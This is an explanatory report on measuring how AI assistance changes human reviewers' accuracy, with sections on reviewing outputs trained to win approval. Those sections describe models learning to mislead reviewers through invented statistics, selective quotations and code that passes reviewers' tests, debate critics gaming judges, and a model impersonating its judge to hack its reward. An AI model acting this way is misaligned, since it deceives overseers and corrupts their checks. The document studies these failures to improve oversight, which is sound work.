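The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the table can be checked with the formula. With quotations, 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 gives 73.3%, which matches the reported figure. For people without help, the formula gives 67.4%. The paper gives two values for unaided accuracy, 67.3% in an appendix and 69.3% in a chart caption. The calculated value supports the appendix, so quotations raised accuracy by about 6 points rather than 4.

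Quotations were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy by more than chance would explain. They helped where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Full notes, which added the AI's reasoning and verdicts, nearly doubled the gain where the AI was right, from 8 points to about 15, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points where it was wrong. The full notes had the most influence of any form of help, but because these effects largely offset each other, average accuracy was only 2.5 points higher than with no help.

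Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the search results and the opposing notes, since neither changed their accuracy much. This seems unlikely for the search results, because people took longer per sentence with them than with any other form of help. They probably read the results but gained little from them. A better version of the opposing notes might have been a fairer test, since the AI had no training in arguing both sides and people had to read twice as much text as in the next-longest condition.

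The split is limited because it sorts sentences by the AI's final verdict. The AI can find the right web page and then draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who sees only the page may do better. This may be why, on sentences where the AI was wrong, people were if anything slightly more accurate with quotations than unaided. So people didn't always see something misleading when the AI was wrong.

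### Which display is best depends on *p*

Keeping the accuracies from the DeepMind experiment fixed and changing only *p* gives a rough idea of how each display would do with a better or worse assistant:

| AI is right on | No help | Quotations | Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Copying the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 72% | 66% | 50% |
| 60.5% | 67% | 73% | 70% | 60.5% |
| 75% | 69% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
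| 90% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

Quotations alone are the best choice when the AI is right on less than about 74% of items. Between about 74% and 76%, the fuller notes are best, but only by a fraction of a point. Above that, a team would do better to drop the reviewers and use the AI's verdicts.

The exact values depend on the fixed accuracies, but the ranking changes in the data too. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. This made no practical difference in their system, because the AI alone did even better on those sentences.

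A team has good reason to choose the display after deciding which items people will review, because routing sends people the items on which the AI is least reliable, and showing the AI's verdicts does the most harm on those items. A team that tested its displays on a random sample of outputs could easily pick the one that shows the most information, then use it only on the items where it works worst.

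### How much of the gain came from practice

In the DeepMind study's best-known result, routing reached 91.3% accuracy when people had quotations, compared with 89.3% when they had no help. The difference is statistically significant, but the 89.3% uses ratings from the first wave, while the 91.3% comes from an extra wave open to all previous participants. Many of the people with quotations may therefore also have had more practice, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge could be one reason for the high accuracy.

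Their last wave shows how much practice can matter. Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the low-confidence sentences, they reached 74.1%, slightly more than people with quotations had managed in the second wave. (Some of this may be selection, if the more capable people were likelier to come back.) Routing gave these results:

| Wave | People without help | People with quotations |
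|---|---|---|
| First | 89.3% | – |
| Extra wave | – | 91.3% |
| Last | 90.3% | 90.5% |

In the last wave, quotations added 0.2 points. By then, unaided people had closed half of the two-point gap, even though each sentence got fewer votes than in the earlier waves.

The second wave gives another rough estimate of how much quotations help. Its groups worked at the same time, so practice can't explain the 6-point gain from quotations. But people judged only 15% of the sentences, so a 6-point gain on those adds about 0.9 points overall, though majority voting could make this larger or smaller. Both estimates suggest that quotations account for perhaps half of the headline gain, but the extra wave had no unaided group to test this against.

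In the last wave, showing people everything, including the confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences to 70.0%, 4 points below that of unaided people. As reviewers improve, they make fewer mistakes that the AI's advice can correct and give more right answers that it can overturn.

Paying people for accuracy also reduced the measured benefit. In one set of experiments, anyone who got at least 80% right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. On sentences the AI got wrong, unaided people were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. The uplift from quotations fell to 3.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided people where the AI was wrong, so the bonus didn't eliminate their over-reliance.

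An uplift therefore applies only to a particular group of reviewers at a particular level of skill and effort. A team that relies on an assistant for months should keep a small unaided group and repeat the comparison, because a display that helps reviewers when they are new may hinder them later.

### Explanations and retrieved passages

An earlier experiment found much the same trade-off with a different model and task. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other crowdworkers had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were true. One group saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and another saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which was given the same passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

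| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 77% |

The last two overall figures come from the formula and could be off by a point or two. For explanations, the formula gives 76% where the paper reports 74%, presumably because each person saw a different random selection of 20 claims.

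On average, people did equally well with passages and explanations. But people with explanations were wrong on about two-thirds of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, considerably more than people with neither. Accuracy was 8 points higher with explanations than with passages where GPT-3.5 was right and 19 points lower where it was wrong, so the two would be equal at a *p* of about 70%. This is close to the 74% from the DeepMind figures, although two studies are too few to treat it as a rule.

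No group beat the 78% that people would have scored by copying GPT-3.5. The group with both passages and explanations came closest. Si and colleagues conclude that adding explanations to passages doesn't help, but with only 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 4 points.

In 41% of the cases where people caught a wrong explanation, their comments show they noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Asking GPT-3.5 to argue both sides gave people a similar clue, because it sometimes supported the same answer twice. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so reviewers may find the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

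### Missed errors and false alarms

A reviewer can make a mistake by accepting a faulty output, which is a *missed error*, or by rejecting a sound one, which is a *false alarm*. This distinction is separate from whether the assistant is right, because a wrong assistant can mislead people into either mistake, by approving a faulty output or objecting to a sound one. Jain and colleagues report only the share of correct decisions, so it is unclear whether quotations helped people reject false sentences or accept true ones.

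The two mistakes rarely cost the same. If *f* is the share of outputs that are faulty, the expected cost of a reviewer's mistakes is:

> cost per output = *f* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *f*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

In the earlier invented example of 100 outputs, 40 of them faulty, the assistant reduced a fallible reviewer's missed errors from 20 to 14 and increased their false alarms from 6 to 11. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point. But if a missed error counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total of mistakes falls by more than a quarter, from 206 to 151.

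The assistant's net benefit depends on how common faulty outputs are. Suppose the same reviewer checks 1,000 outputs at work and only 40 are faulty. The assistant still prevents six missed errors, but false alarms rise from 96 to 176. It is worth using only if a missed error does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. Researchers should therefore report the rates of both missed errors and false alarms, so that each team can weigh the two mistakes for itself and use its own share of faulty outputs.

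Having both rates also shows whether an assistant has made people better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones or just quicker to object. A standard measure of this ability is *d′* (d-prime):

> *d′* = *z*(share of faulty outputs rejected) − *z*(share of sound outputs rejected)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who rejects faulty and sound outputs equally often has a *d′* of 0. In the invented example, the reviewer rejected 50% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the sound ones without help, and 65% and 18% with the assistant. Both pairs give a *d′* of about 1.3. The assistant made this reviewer stricter but no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, and an instruction to reject more outputs might have had the same effect.

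If every item in a test is faulty, we can't tell whether raters who find fault are skilled or just strict. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), people with relevant degrees rated short AI answers to questions about climate change. GPT-4 critiqued each answer on eight qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and tone, and supported some critiques with quotations from Wikipedia. To check whether the critiques revealed real problems, the researchers wrote 30 answers, each with one known flaw, and gave each answer to three raters.

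| Who noticed the flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rater | 25 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| At least two | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| All three | 10 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The critiques seem to have reduced missed errors, although a difference of five answers out of 30 could be due to chance. The test couldn't measure false alarms.

False alarms are a serious possibility because the critiques lowered ratings substantially in the main study. Raters who had never seen a critique gave GPT-4's answers an average of 4.32 out of 5 for completeness, while those who had critiques gave them 2.61. For accuracy, the averages were 4.49 and 3.67. These answers had no known correct ratings, so the lower scores could reflect real flaws, excessive strictness or both. GPT-4 was instructed to dispute the claim that an answer was good unless it fully agreed, which may have encouraged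 it to find fault.

One critique was that an answer about how much cows contribute to climate change left out ways to reduce their emissions. The question hadn't asked for these, and the raters rightly ignored the critique and gave the answer 4.6 for completeness. A shorter answer to the same question got much the same critique and a rating of 2. It may have deserved the low rating for other reasons, but the ratings alone don't show whether the critique contributed to it.

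The effect also persisted when raters no longer had critiques. Raters who had used critiques in earlier studies but had none this time gave 3.30 for completeness, which fell between the scores from raters with critiques and raters who had never seen one. For tone, they gave 3.24, about as strict as the 3.26 from raters with critiques, while raters who had never seen one gave 4.35. Bulian and colleagues take this as a sign that raters learn from the assistance. The raters may have learned to recognise real flaws, or just picked up GPT-4's standards. Either way, they would have made a poor unaided comparison group.

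### Confidence

Reviewers' confidence matters whenever a team uses it to decide what to do next, such as which decisions to send to a second reviewer. A reviewer is *calibrated* if they are right on 90% of the decisions they call 90% certain, 60% of those they call 60% certain, and so on. A common way to score this is the *Brier score*:

> Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − outcome)²

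The outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Here are three reviewers who each get 70 out of 100 decisions right:

| How the reviewer states confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.27 |
| 70% every time | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 decisions (45 right) and 50% on the rest (25 right) | 0.17 |

The reviewer who always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help find mistakes. The third reviewer is also calibrated, and rechecking their 50 doubtful decisions would cover 25 of the 30 mistakes.

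Si and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. With any kind of help, average confidence was above 0.6 even on wrong decisions. People who saw passages were more confident than those who saw only explanations, whether they were right or wrong. Passages were the more reliable form of help, but they didn't make low confidence a better sign of a wrong decision. These ratings can't strictly test calibration, because people who choose 4 out of 5 may not mean they have a 75% chance of being right, so it is better to ask for a probability.

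Researchers should also report confidence separately for the items on which the assistant is wrong. An assistant does more damage if it leaves people certain of their wrong answers, as GPT-4's answers tended to do in the web-research experiment by Recchia and colleagues, than if it leaves them doubtful. The DeepMind crowdworkers rated their confidence in every decision, but Jain and colleagues didn't use these ratings in their analysis, so we don't know how sure people were when the full notes misled them.

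### Time, cost and satisfaction

Some assistants mainly save time. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people averaged 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations, 2.53 with passages and 2.7 with both. Dividing these times by accuracy gives about 1.4 minutes per correct decision with explanations and 3.5 with passages.

This ratio is easy to understand but a poor target. Someone who copied GPT-3.5's verdict in five seconds would be right 78% of the time and would need only about six seconds per correct decision, so the ratio favours deference over any amount of checking. It is safer to put a price on both time and mistakes:

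> total cost = minutes spent × cost per minute + cost of missed errors + cost of false alarms

The same method works when mistakes are counted separately for claims the AI got right and claims it got wrong. Checking 100 claims took people about 152 minutes longer with passages than with explanations, which comes to about $35 at $14 an hour, the minimum that participants earned. Over those 100 claims, people with passages repeated about four fewer of GPT-3.5's mistakes, but they also got wrong about six more of the claims that GPT-3.5 had got right. If all mistakes are equally bad, explanations are the better choice, because they led to fewer mistakes in total and took less time.

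Passages are worth the extra time only if repeating the AI's mistake is at least about ten times as bad as making a new one. This could be realistic when developers train the same AI on people's decisions, because a person who repeats the AI's mistake tells the developers that a wrong output was right.

Time also depends on the form reviewers fill in. In the climate study, low ratings took longer than high ones, and raters who gave a low rating also had to say what was wrong. An assistant that makes people stricter will therefore slow them down even if its critiques take no time to read. Comparing times for the same decision, such as rejections with and without the assistant, removes most of this effect.

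Satisfaction can help predict whether people will keep using an assistant, but it shouldn't replace the accuracy score or be part of it, because people can prefer the less effective kind of help, as they did in the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues. People's comments in a study by Si and colleagues suggest why. Many said they had trusted GPT-3.5's explanations because they looked convincing, especially with quotations from the passages. Some of the explanations they trusted had wrong quotations or reasoning.

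Helpfulness ratings collected with each decision can also be hard to interpret. Raters in the climate study who found a critique unhelpful tended to give the answer a higher score. Bulian and colleagues see this as evidence that people were thinking critically and not just following GPT-4. But someone who already likes an answer will probably find criticism of it unhelpful, even when the criticism is correct. If the right answers were known, researchers could check whether people find the assistant less helpful when it is wrong.

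## Reviewing outputs trained to win approval

The benefit researchers measure from AI assistance can shrink once a company trains a system on reviewers' verdicts, because the training rewards whatever reviewers approve, including the errors they miss.

### How training selects the errors that reviewers miss

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs, of which 60 are sound, 30 contain an easy error and 10 contain a hard one. Reviewers working alone catch 70% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. With an assistant, they catch 90% of the easy errors and still 20% of the hard ones. They accept 90% of sound outputs in both cases. The developers then train the model to reproduce the mix of outputs that the assisted reviewers approved, and later repeat the process.

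| | Sound outputs | Faulty outputs caught without help | Faulty outputs caught with the assistant | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 15 points |
| After one round | 83% | 34% | 39% | 5 points |
| After two rounds | 88% | 22% | 23% | 1 point |

The assistant is as good as before at each kind of error, but its benefit almost disappears because few of the errors it helps with are left. This is partly a success, since the model now makes far fewer mistakes. But reviewers with the assistant still miss 9 faulty outputs per 100, compared with 11 at the start. A team that applied the original miss rate to the 12 faulty outputs that remain would expect to miss only about three.

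*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that many of these mistakes will look unlike human ones, in which case experience of checking colleagues' work may not help much.

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. If each reviewer misses a random 80% of the hard errors, five reviewers will together catch about 67%. If the same 80% fool everybody, five reviewers will catch 20%, the same as one. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes between noise in human judgement, which more sampling can overcome, and systematic error. Training on many people's verdicts mostly exploits systematic errors, because when an error fools only one reviewer, the others rarely approve it.

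### Whose blind spots the training exploits

People are too slow and expensive to judge every output during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect a limited number of human verdicts, fit a *reward model* to imitate them, and train the system to score well with the reward model. Training on human feedback therefore usually means training on the scores of a model that reproduces human reviewers' weaknesses and has some of its own.

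Developers can also use an ordinary language model as the judge instead of human verdicts. The trained system may then learn tricks that work only on that model, though people can often spot them. In an older case, a model trained to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality wrote barely readable summaries that any reader could have rejected.

The errors that matter most for human review are those that fool both the simulated reviewer and people. A confident tone or a skipped step in an argument might fool both. A reward model trained on hurried people's verdicts is especially likely to miss the same errors they did, since those verdicts treated the errors as acceptable.

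### Models that became more convincing but not more accurate

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could review a model's outputs before and after this kind of training. They used two tasks:

- *Story questions.* A version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 reviewers were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students.
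- *Programming.* A version of DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could write their own tests and run it. The ten reviewers were students with experience of Python.

The researchers trained the story model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated the verdicts of the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, who had no time limit but couldn't read the story. The other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

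For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. In a pilot, people wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so they used a simulated reviewer that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

Real people then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The table counts missed errors only on questions that the model got wrong both times:

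| | Wrong decisions, before | Wrong decisions, after | Missed errors, before | Missed errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judges' verdicts | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward, reviewers were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

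Reviewers used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort doesn't explain the result. The decline was also widespread. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of reviewers made more mistakes after training.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answer was actually correct. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the other models to mislead people.

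The trained story model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The original model often started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. (In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people caught many of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations because of such contradictions. An assistant that works by pointing them out would lose much of its value here.)

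The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a reviewer wrote. In one pair, the trained model's program passed all of the reviewers' tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full test set, while the original model's program passed 58.3%.

The programming result is also the clearest evidence here that outputs that exploit a simulated reviewer's weaknesses can exploit people's too. The reward used no human verdicts, but it imitated a human habit. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people, which would make it a good simulated reviewer by the standards of a validation study. Training against it still made people worse at reviewing, possibly because a simulated reviewer that behaves like people also misses the same problems.

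These were small models by current standards, and the reviewers had no AI assistance, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a modern review system. The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on theirs. An assistant that does well on inserted errors could fail in the same way on errors that result from training.

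### Solutions trained to be easy to check

Training against a simulated reviewer can also help people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. In their main setup, the smaller model's initial training used a thousandth as much computing power as the larger model's.

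In each round, the small model, called the *verifier*, first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model, the *prover*, is then trained in two roles. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, so it learns from the errors that fooled earlier verifiers. The method requires an answer key, which developers don't have for the outputs that are hardest to review.

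The researchers then tested whether solutions that were easier for the verifier to check were also easier for people. They recruited 75 people and gave them 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

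People checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as it went through more rounds of training. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems. The paper plots people's accuracy without stating the percentages, but the order of the results is clear. The training kept solutions from becoming harder to check as the model improved, but didn't make them easier to check than at the start.

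That is still useful, because ordinary training did make solutions harder to check. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it solved the most problems, but people became slower and less accurate at checking its work. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. So outputs can get harder to review even when the training doesn't reward fooling anyone. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy that the helpful prover lost in exchange for clarity a "legibility tax".

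The result for deliberately wrong solutions is less favourable and much less certain. Early in training, the sneaky prover's errors were often absurd. One solution to a problem about lemonade discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". Later errors were more local. In a problem about painting 1,150 square feet with gallons that each cover 400, every step looks reasonable except one, where the prover wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons. The quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough.

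In a pilot with only ten people, participants caught a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, but the share fell from round to round. They had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because of learning and fatigue. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning can't, because it should have made people better.

The same pilot included solutions from a simpler form of training that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. Verifiers also generally became harder to fool over successive rounds of this training, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. So a simulated reviewer can become more reliable without any sign that people find the outputs easier to judge.

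The results also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main setup, training became unstable and produced rambling solutions. A verifier as large as the prover led to a prover that was good at mathematics but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. The researchers can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If the pattern is real, a team can't assume that a stronger simulated reviewer will make outputs easier for people to check.

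### Training through debate

An assistant that argues against an output could expose the tricks that would otherwise win approval. The inventors of debate proposed it for this purpose, as a way to train AI systems. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against copies of themselves, but the judges were language models. Three studies from 2026 that trained or selected outputs through debate also used language models as judges.

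Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games*, trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3-30B, on competition mathematics. One copy proposed a solution, the other criticised it, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was valid. The proposals became more accurate over training, and they improved more than when the judge saw only the proposal. However, the judge also increasingly rejected correct solutions.

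The critic had learned to condemn every proposal harshly, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the version with more turns, it first agreed that the proposal looked right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers blame the rules of the game, which rewarded the critic only for getting proposals rejected and gave it the last word. The same pattern emerged more slowly with a stronger judge. These results come from a single training run per setup, and no human acted as judge.

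Here the harm came from false alarms, not missed errors. The result also shows why developers shouldn't reward an assistant for changing reviewers' minds. Khan and colleagues similarly found that making consultants more persuasive made model judges less accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, got a better result with stronger models and harder mathematics. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to exploit the judge by adding comments that impersonated it. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

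With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer, and the model's accuracy didn't collapse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

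This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early experiments without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

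When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the question. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver began using capital letters and accusations in its replies.

No human judged any of these debates either. People would presumably notice a solution written as if by the judge, so the drop in accuracy without a critic may overstate how easily the same outputs would fool them. They might miss an invented quotation, though, especially if they were short of time.

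In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used selection instead of training: a model wrote several answers, and the researchers kept the one that did best with a weaker model as the judge. Too much selection could favour answers that suited the judge's quirks, but more rounds of debate reduced this problem. Selecting answers against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising the critic too. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, however, preliminary trials with fixed critics did no better than having no critic. The two studies used different tasks and optimised the answers to different degrees, so it is unclear how long an assistant stays useful once developers stop updating it.

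According to Carro and colleagues, a theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. The paper does not test this on human judges. Carro and colleagues found that people's combined votes were more accurate after a debate, but nobody had trained the debaters to exploit those people. A jury might do worse against debaters that had learned which mistakes its members share.

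### A before-and-after test

Wen and Kirchner tested trained outputs on people who had no assistant. The debate studies had critics but no people. A team that wants to know whether its assistant will keep helping needs to combine the two:

1. Freeze the assistant, including its prompt, and set aside test questions with known answers that play no part in training.
2. Collect the model's outputs on the test questions before any training for approval.
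3. Train the model to win approval from reviewers who have the assistant's notes, or from a simulated reviewer that has them. Then collect new outputs on the same questions.
4. Recruit reviewers whose verdicts played no part in the training. Randomly assign them to work with or without the assistant, and show them a random mix of old and new outputs without saying which is which. Nobody should see the same question twice.
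5. Compare missed errors in the four groups, along with false alarms and the model's own accuracy.

In the third step, the team could use selection instead of training, which takes fewer resources. For example, it could generate 16 outputs per question and keep the one that a simulated reviewer rates highest. But Wells and colleagues note that selection finds only behaviour that the model already shows reasonably often, while training can gradually lead it to behaviour that was almost absent at first. The team can therefore skip training if selection alone defeats the assistant, but if it doesn't, training still might.

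The reviewers should be new because the original reviewers have had practice with the model's outputs and the model may have learned their particular habits. If new reviewers also miss more errors after the model's training, the blind spots are probably common among reviewers.

All four groups are necessary because missed errors can rise for different reasons. Here are two invented outcomes:

| Missed errors | Before training | After training, outcome A | After training, outcome B |
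|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| With the assistant | 30% | 45% | 50% |

In outcome A, the outputs have become harder for everyone to check, but the assistant still prevents as many missed errors as before. In outcome B, the outputs are no harder for people to check on their own, but the assistant prevents fewer missed errors because training has produced errors that get past it. The obvious response to B is to improve the assistant, while in A the team may do better to change what the training rewards.

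A higher miss rate could also just mean that the model has stopped making easy mistakes. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing missed errors only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The team can also train another copy of the model on the correct answers and have people review its outputs. If its errors are equally hard to catch, pressure to win approval isn't the main cause of the higher miss rate. Reviewers should see the same share of faulty outputs from each version, since the error rate affects how much people trust the outputs.

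Testing outputs from several points in training is worthwhile. In the 2026 debate study, the model's accuracy without a critic rose before it fell, so a single early test would have missed the decline. Reviewers should see outputs from the different stages in random order, unlike in the pilot with sneaky solutions.

The full test is expensive because estimating how much an assistant's benefit has changed takes about four times as many judgements as estimating the benefit once with the same precision. With 400 independent judgements of faulty outputs in each of the four groups and miss rates near 50%, the margin of error on the change is about 10 percentage points. A team can start by running the frozen assistant on the old and new outputs without any reviewers. If the assistant flags a much smaller share of the real errors in the new outputs, the team can fix that before paying reviewers.

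## Trials with reviewers at work

Most of the experiments described so far used outputs that nobody was going to rely on. Reviewers at work face different conditions, so an AI assistant may help them more or less than the experiments suggest.

Errors are usually much rarer at work than in tests. If half the outputs in a test are faulty, reviewers keep finding errors and so keep looking for them, while someone who has approved 60 sound outputs in a row has little reason to expect a problem in the next one. Deadlines limit how many of an assistant's claims people can check, and fatigue builds up over a long day. Over several months, people learn which warnings to ignore and get better at the task, as the DeepMind crowdworkers did. They can also choose when to use the assistant, perhaps only when they are unsure or in a hurry. Their mistakes also have consequences, since a programmer who approves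 a bug may have to fix it later, and one who rejects sound code holds up a colleague.

It's hard to correct a laboratory result for these differences because they could increase or decrease the assistant's benefit. A tired reviewer might gain more than a fresh one from a list of likely errors, or might just copy it. The alternative is a field trial, in which researchers randomly choose which part of the real work is done with the assistant.

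### Ways to randomise real work

| What researchers randomise | What the trial estimates | How results can spill over |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The effect of the assistant's notes on one item | Reviewers apply what they learn to unaided items |
| Reviewers | The effect of giving a person access | Colleagues pass on advice or review the same item |
| Teams | The effect of a whole team adopting the assistant | Teams that work together influence each other |
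| Starting dates | The effect of adoption and how it changes over time | Teams change their habits while they wait |
| Access to the assistant on planted errors | The effect on how many known errors people catch | Reviewers become more suspicious of everything |

Assignment by item needs the fewest people but is the most exposed to spillover. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors before they have an assistant, then get one for half of their items and catch 65% of the errors there. If they also learn from its notes and catch 58% of errors on the other items, the measured benefit will be 7 percentage points instead of 15. If they instead spend so long on the notes that they rush the other items and catch only 45%, the measured benefit will be 20 points.

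Assigning whole teams avoids most of this. It also captures changes in the work being reviewed, such as programmers submitting rougher code because they expect the assistant to catch their mistakes. But if members of a team perform alike, 20 teams of ten may give little more information than 20 people.

With a staggered introduction, every team eventually gets the assistant and researchers randomise the order. This suits a company that has already decided to adopt it. Each month, researchers compare the teams that have the assistant with those still waiting. A plain before-and-after comparison would mix the assistant's effect with that of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a better model writing the code. Updates to the assistant are also a problem, so researchers should freeze its version or at least record it.

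Planted errors give faster results. Reviewers agree in advance that known errors will sometimes appear among their real items, but they don't know when. The researchers must remove every planted error before anyone uses the work. Reviewers may catch planted errors at a different rate than natural ones, and they may look harder than usual because they know about the arrangement.

In any of these designs, reviewers may ignore the assistant, so the fair comparison is between everyone with access and everyone without it, including those who had access but didn't use it. If access reduces the rate of missed errors by 2 percentage points, reviewers use the assistant on 40% of items, and access has no effect on the other items, then the reduction on the items where they used it is about 5 percentage points (2 ÷ 0.4).

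The number of *escaped defects*, which are errors that remain after a reviewer has approved the work, is a better outcome than the number of an assistant's comments that people accept. Companies often count accepted comments, but a reviewer who defers to the assistant accepts all of them. Escaped defects take time to surface, and detecting a change in their rate requires a large trial. If 2% of approved outputs have a serious defect, detecting a fall to 1.5% with 80% power takes about 10,800 outputs in each arm, even if all the outputs are independent and every defect is found. Nobody normally finds out about sound outputs that reviewers rejected, so experts should also audit a random sample of decisions without knowing which arm they came from.

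### Code review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 participants, all but one of whom were professional developers at the time. They reviewed short Java or Python programs in an ordinary code editor and could run the code and its tests. The researchers had planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to serious bugs, across 12 programs. One bug made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16.

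There were 24 reviews in each of three conditions. Developers worked without an AI review, started from one by GPT-4, or started from a flawless review that identified every planted issue. The researchers wrote the flawless reviews, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told participants that the reviews were automatically generated.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Flawless review |
|---|---|---|---|
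| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

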